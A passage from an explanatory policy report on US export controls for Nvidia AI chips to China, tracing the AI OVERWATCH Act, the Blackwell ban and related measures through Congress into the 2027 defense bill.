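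The Shenzhen meeting fits Schumer's description less well. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had announced its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, and they took effect on the day of the meeting. That timing would be strange if Trump mainly saw controls as something to give away, although he might have added one to have more to trade. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China amid tensions* (2026) reported that his cabinet was divided over how to deal with advanced chips reaching China, and this division may explain the timing better than any plan.

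EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Trump appeared to distinguish between the most advanced chips, which he would keep from China, and less advanced ones, which America could keep selling. That is roughly the policy he announced in December 2025. China had threatened countermeasures over the data center rule, and its suspension of the minerals ban was due to expire later in November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

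### Whether Nvidia set the policy

Cass charged that policy had been "seemingly reshaped by business executives" who put short-term profit ahead of the national interest. He named Huang, who had said that "China hawk" should be a badge of shame. He also argued that the industry gave contradictory reasons, sometimes saying that American technology would dominate China for good and sometimes that China was catching up so fast that America might as well profit while it could.

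Reuters reported that Huang lobbied for months before the decision, and Roll Call describes a personal relationship between him and Trump. The approval also gave Nvidia much of what it wanted. This does not prove that Huang's lobbying caused the approval, and Sacks and Lutnick had their own arguments for selling to China.

Nvidia also lost several important arguments. Trump refused to let it sell the B30A and took a quarter of the H200's value. In November his administration restricted the foreign data centers where Chinese customers had been renting Nvidia's chips. Cass's word "reshaped" is defensible if it means Huang helped persuade Trump to reverse course on one chip, but the record does not support a broader claim that Nvidia decides what China may buy.

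Internal records would show more about Huang's part in the decision. The Delaware shareholders asked for Nvidia's records, while Meeks and Warren demanded the Commerce Department's. Cass told the committee that what was "going on now, behind closed doors," could not continue. He proposed a larger role for Congress, a remedy that did not depend on proving anyone's motives.

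## How Congress tried to gain a say over chip sales

The bill that Cass endorsed, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving a sale of advanced AI chips to China. Mast introduced it on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 decision. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put a version of it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. That version would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. H200 sales would remain legal, but Congress would review them.

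### What the original bill covered

The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a 2025 House bill, would require a license for any chip designed or marketed for data centers that meets one of several technical tests. One test is a total processing performance of at least 4,800, which the H200 far exceeds. Another is a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which covers the H20 despite its low processing performance.

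The requirement applies to buyers in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. Nvidia would therefore need a license to supply Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS could not issue a general license covering many sales at once.

BIS would have to send a license application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving it. The committees would learn how many chips were involved, who would use them and on what conditions.

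The bill would also cancel existing licenses for these sales on the day it became law. BIS would then have to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a national security strategy on chip exports. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would decide how long the freeze lasted.

In return, American companies that met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States could send chips to their own data centers in most other countries without a license. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised this combination of oversight and "faster exports to trusted allies" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

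Meeks's competing bill would forbid licenses for China, so Congress would have none to review. But according to BillTrack50, Meeks also cosponsored Mast's bill, as did McCaul and Sherman. Meeks may have concluded that a review was the most he could get from a Republican Congress.

### How Congress could block a sale

Under Mast's original bill, Congress could stop a license by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. A joint resolution goes to the president like any other bill, so Trump could veto one against a sale that his administration wanted. To override him, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

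The deadline makes this harder still, because the Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. A president who used all of that time, which is 11 or 12 calendar days, would leave Congress about 18 days to pass the resolution and then override the veto.

The bill makes it easier to get a vote in the Senate. It borrows a procedure from a 1976 arms export law that lets senators bring a resolution to the floor even if the committee doesn't act on it, and limits debate so a minority can't filibuster it. In the House, a resolution would get priority only after the committee had approved it, so an unwilling chairman could hold it back.

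### The record of the arms-sale review

Mast modeled this process on Congress's review of foreign arms sales. FDD Action, an advocacy group affiliated with Pottinger's think tank, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which calls the process "the same oversight process used since 1976."

Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution. The 1976 law originally let the two chambers block a sale without the president's agreement. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated case that Congress could not overrule the executive branch this way, and Congress later switched to joint resolutions, which a president can veto.

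Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the Stinger antiaircraft missiles from the sale, and the Senate then fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

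Supporters of the chip bill can cite the Stingers as evidence that a review may change a sale even when Congress loses the vote. Administrations also often consult committee leaders before formally proposing an arms sale, and sometimes delay or change the sale to meet their objections. This consultation is voluntary, and Mast's bill would not require it for chips.

Mast's original bill is stricter than the arms law in two ways. The arms law requires a review only for sales above a certain value, while his bill would cover even a license for a single server. The arms law also lets a president skip the review by declaring an emergency, as the Trump administration did with the 2019 sales, but his bill has no such exception.

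Early notice might matter more than the power to block a sale. BIS approved New Matrix, the company with the empty office in Beijing, without telling the public. Mast published the license records in November 2026, months after the approvals. If the bill had been in force, committee staff would have had the company's name at least 30 days before BIS could issue the license, and could have asked someone to visit the address.

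### What officials would have to certify

The original bill would also require BIS to make three promises about every sale. They could restrict sales more than the vote would:

1. The buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country such as China, even indirectly.
2. The sale will not reduce the supply of chips for Americans, and there is enough high-bandwidth memory to meet all American demand.
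3. The sale will not harm the American advantage over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.

An official who took the third promise literally could approve almost no sales, since every H200 sent to China adds to Chinese compute. The second promise would have been almost impossible to make during the 2026 memory shortage. BIS might decide that only a substantial effect counts, but its own judgment would then again determine how many chips China could buy.

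In June 2026 Mast proposed adding a revised version to the House defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would also make BIS certify that the government "has no information indicating" that a buyer supports China's military or intelligence services. It is hard to see how BIS could certify that for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or BYD while all four were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The companies' denials would not change this, because the certification concerns the information the government has.

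The Senate's defense bill appears to be milder. According to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), BIS would certify that exports would not undermine American supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access. The January rule already calls for similar assurances from exporters, but under the bill officials would have to vouch for them to Congress. Banks, an Indiana Republican and the bill's chief sponsor in the Senate, does not mention a promise about total computing power in this summary.

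### The defeat of the GAIN AI Act

Congress had already failed to restrict chip sales through the defense bill in 2025. The Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have put American customers first, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill that December, MeriTalk reported. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Nvidia had lobbied against the act with White House support.

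Banks says the January rule adopted the "core principles" of the GAIN AI Act, and the rule's ban on delaying American orders resembles what he had proposed. But BIS can change its rule on its own, while changing the act would have required Congress.

### From committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act with support from both parties on January 21, 2026, a week after its hearing on AI and China. Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that the committee had added a ban of at least two years on Blackwell sales to China, and that the vote was likely to cause a rift with the administration.

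The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) quotes Mast as saying that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent." Within months, BIS had approved 225,000 chips for those two companies. But his committee also presented the bill as writing the January rule's security requirements into law. Republicans could therefore vote for it as a defense of Trump's policy, even though it would limit what his officials could approve.

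Arguing for the bill, FDD Action cited McGuire and warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The 50 percent cap in the January rule would allow far fewer, but Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS could raise the cap without asking Congress.

On April 30, Banks and Warren introduced a companion bill in the Senate, joined by Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) kept the 30-day wait, extended it to 60 days for applications sent during the summer, and banned the most powerful chips. Congress would still learn about each sale in advance, but the bill dropped the special resolution for blocking one. To stop a sale, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law, which usually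 takes 60 votes in the Senate.

Mast's June amendment restored the joint resolution without the procedure that would have guaranteed a Senate vote.

| Proposal | Blackwell | H200 | How Congress could block a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeks's bill | Banned | Banned | Not needed |
| Mast's bill, December 2025 | Reviewed | Reviewed | Joint resolution, with a fast track in the Senate |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Banned | Reviewed | Ordinary law |
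| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Banned | Reviewed | Joint resolution, without the fast track |
| Package described in December 2026 | Banned for at least 18 months | Reviewed | Some power to block within 30 days |

### What the Blackwell ban would do

The Senate bill and Mast's amendment define the banned chips in the same way. The main limit is a TPP of 21,000, the ceiling in the January rule. Blackwell chips exceed it, at about 36,000, while the H200 is well below it, at 15,832. Both measures also ban chips with a performance density of 21 or more. The H200 is narrowly under that limit, at about 19 (its TPP divided by its 814 square millimeters of silicon).

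Much lower limits apply to chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026. A new data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 could not go to China at all, although the H200 scores more than three times as high. These limits would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China that was just weak enough to qualify, as it did with the H800 and H20. They also address McGuire's worry that each new generation would be used to justify selling the previous one.

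Neither text contains an end date, though news reports called this a two-year ban. BIS could not change the technical limits until 24 months after the administration submitted its strategy to Congress. It could then raise them enough to allow Blackwell if a majority of the agencies that review export policy agreed and the change did not harm national security. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) overstated the bill's effect when it said the bill would keep the most capable chips from adversaries "under any circumstances."

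In July, negotiators shortened the proposed ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office. If the ban began when the law passed in December 2026, it would end around June 2028. The six-month difference matters less for Blackwell, which will be an old chip by then, than for the newer Rubin.

### The two companion bills

The AI OVERWATCH Act joined the defense bill together with two other measures.

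The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggling. Text that Huizenga offered for the defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. Faisal says the final version allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Nvidia had already announced on November 30 that specialized cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its chip-tracking software.

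The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. It would give American allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones, and would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Pottinger had asked for this in January. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so ASML could still maintain restricted machines in China with the American government's permission.

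Of the three measures, this one could slow Huawei the most. The AI OVERWATCH Act limits the American chips that China can buy but does nothing to stop Chinese factories from making more of their own.

### How the measures reached the final negotiations

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill 18 to 9 on June 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Banks announced on July 14 that he had secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act. He and his allies had gotten all three measures into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble before debate.

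That was a sign of support from senior senators, but not a vote on the measures. On the same day, Democrats blocked the start of debate because they objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. Three months later, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defense bill that the full House had passed with one that had only cleared a Senate committee. The two chambers then had to agree on a final text.

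### Who opposed the bills, and why

The White House had not taken a public position on the measures when they were added to the defense bill in July, and it does not appear to have taken one by early December. But its officials had suggested objections. Kratsios said in January that BIS already had the powers it needed, and Bessent said in November that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions.

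The bill's supporters wanted to make it harder for BIS to approve H200 sales. Kratsios was right that BIS could already refuse any sale, but that power does not make approvals harder. A statutory ban would also keep Trump from offering Blackwell chips to Xi in trade talks. That is a drawback if he might get something valuable in return, such as secure supplies of critical minerals, but a benefit to anyone who agrees with Finer that security controls should not be traded for concessions.

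On September 30, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were privately lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the measures. Warren publicly attacked Nvidia's influence and pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

Tiahrt (2026) made the industry's case publicly in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, arguing that the measures would harm American chip companies and did not belong in the defense bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would probably do little harm at first, because Nvidia had never been allowed to sell Blackwell chips in China and had stopped shipping licensed H200s there by mid-November. The Act would hurt the company more if it hoped to sell newer chips to China later.

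The Chinese government also objected, denouncing the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This makes more sense as a complaint about the MATCH Act than about the H200, because China was itself keeping the H200 out at the time, and Chinese chipmakers use foreign machines that need regular servicing.

### What changed in November

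Support grew after the press began examining Huang's private life. International Business Times' *Bipartisan Efforts To Restrict Chinese Access To Advanced AI Tech* (2026) reported on November 15 that lawmakers of both parties were backing tighter restrictions after scrutiny of his relationship with an alleged Chinese agent. Four days later, Mast published the license records, which gave lawmakers a more direct reason to question how BIS was handling the sales.

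Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 but was back in the job by December 3, when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Senators asked him about smuggling, his relationship with Alice Huang and Nvidia's sales to her former company, Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips to China remained unproven. Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China. Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but this was not an admission that Nvidia helped them.

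The support of the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, mattered more to the bills than anything Huang said, because the committee oversees export controls and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. He gave it shortly before opening the hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as reporting that this was the first time he had signaled support.

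The timing suggests that the scandal helped persuade Scott, or at least made it harder for him to refuse. In his opening statement he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." But the scandal cannot explain why the measures were in the defense bill, since Banks had gotten them into the Senate package four months before Huang resigned. The compromises probably helped too, since senators who disliked a two-year ban or an absolute ban on servicing ASML's machines had less to object to by December.

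Nvidia may also have softened its opposition. At the hearing, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill the year before, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

Senators were also turning their attention from Nvidia to the officials who approved its sales. Paktechstan, the outlet that published Faisal's article, reported on December 4 that senators had voted to subpoena Lutnick if he did not attend a December 17 hearing on Nvidia chips in China.

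### What the package would mean for the H200

As of December 4, 2026, neither chamber had voted on the final defense bill. Leaders expected to release the text within days. Warren summed up the first of the three measures at the hearing as "Don't send chips to China," but the AI OVERWATCH Act would not go that far. Nvidia could still apply to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company, and the application would go through these steps:

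1. BIS would decide whether the sale met the conditions in the January rule.
2. If it wanted to approve the sale, BIS would send the required certifications to the two committees.
3. BIS would wait 30 days, during which Congress could try to block the license.
4. If Congress did not succeed, BIS could issue the license.

The third step is the least certain. Faisal writes that the package would give Congress "a 30-day window to block" licenses for chips the package does not ban. That sounds like Mast's joint resolution, but the Senate bill had no such resolution, and Banks did not mention one when he described the version in the Senate's defense bill. If the final text follows the Senate bill, the 30 days would give lawmakers little more than time to object publicly. If it follows the House bill, they could vote on a resolution to block a license, though the president could veto it.

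It is also unclear whether the final text cancels existing licenses and freezes new ones, as the earlier House and Senate bills would have done. Those provisions would matter for approved H200s that Nvidia has not shipped, but would do little about chips that Chinese companies already have. The number of chips entering mainland China would still depend on Beijing's import permits as well as American law.

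Faisal adds that the package includes language on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers, which Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported. BIS had restricted such rentals by regulation in November, but a law would be harder for a future administration to undo.

Trump cannot veto the chip measures without vetoing the rest of the defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Trump vetoed the bill for 2021 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.
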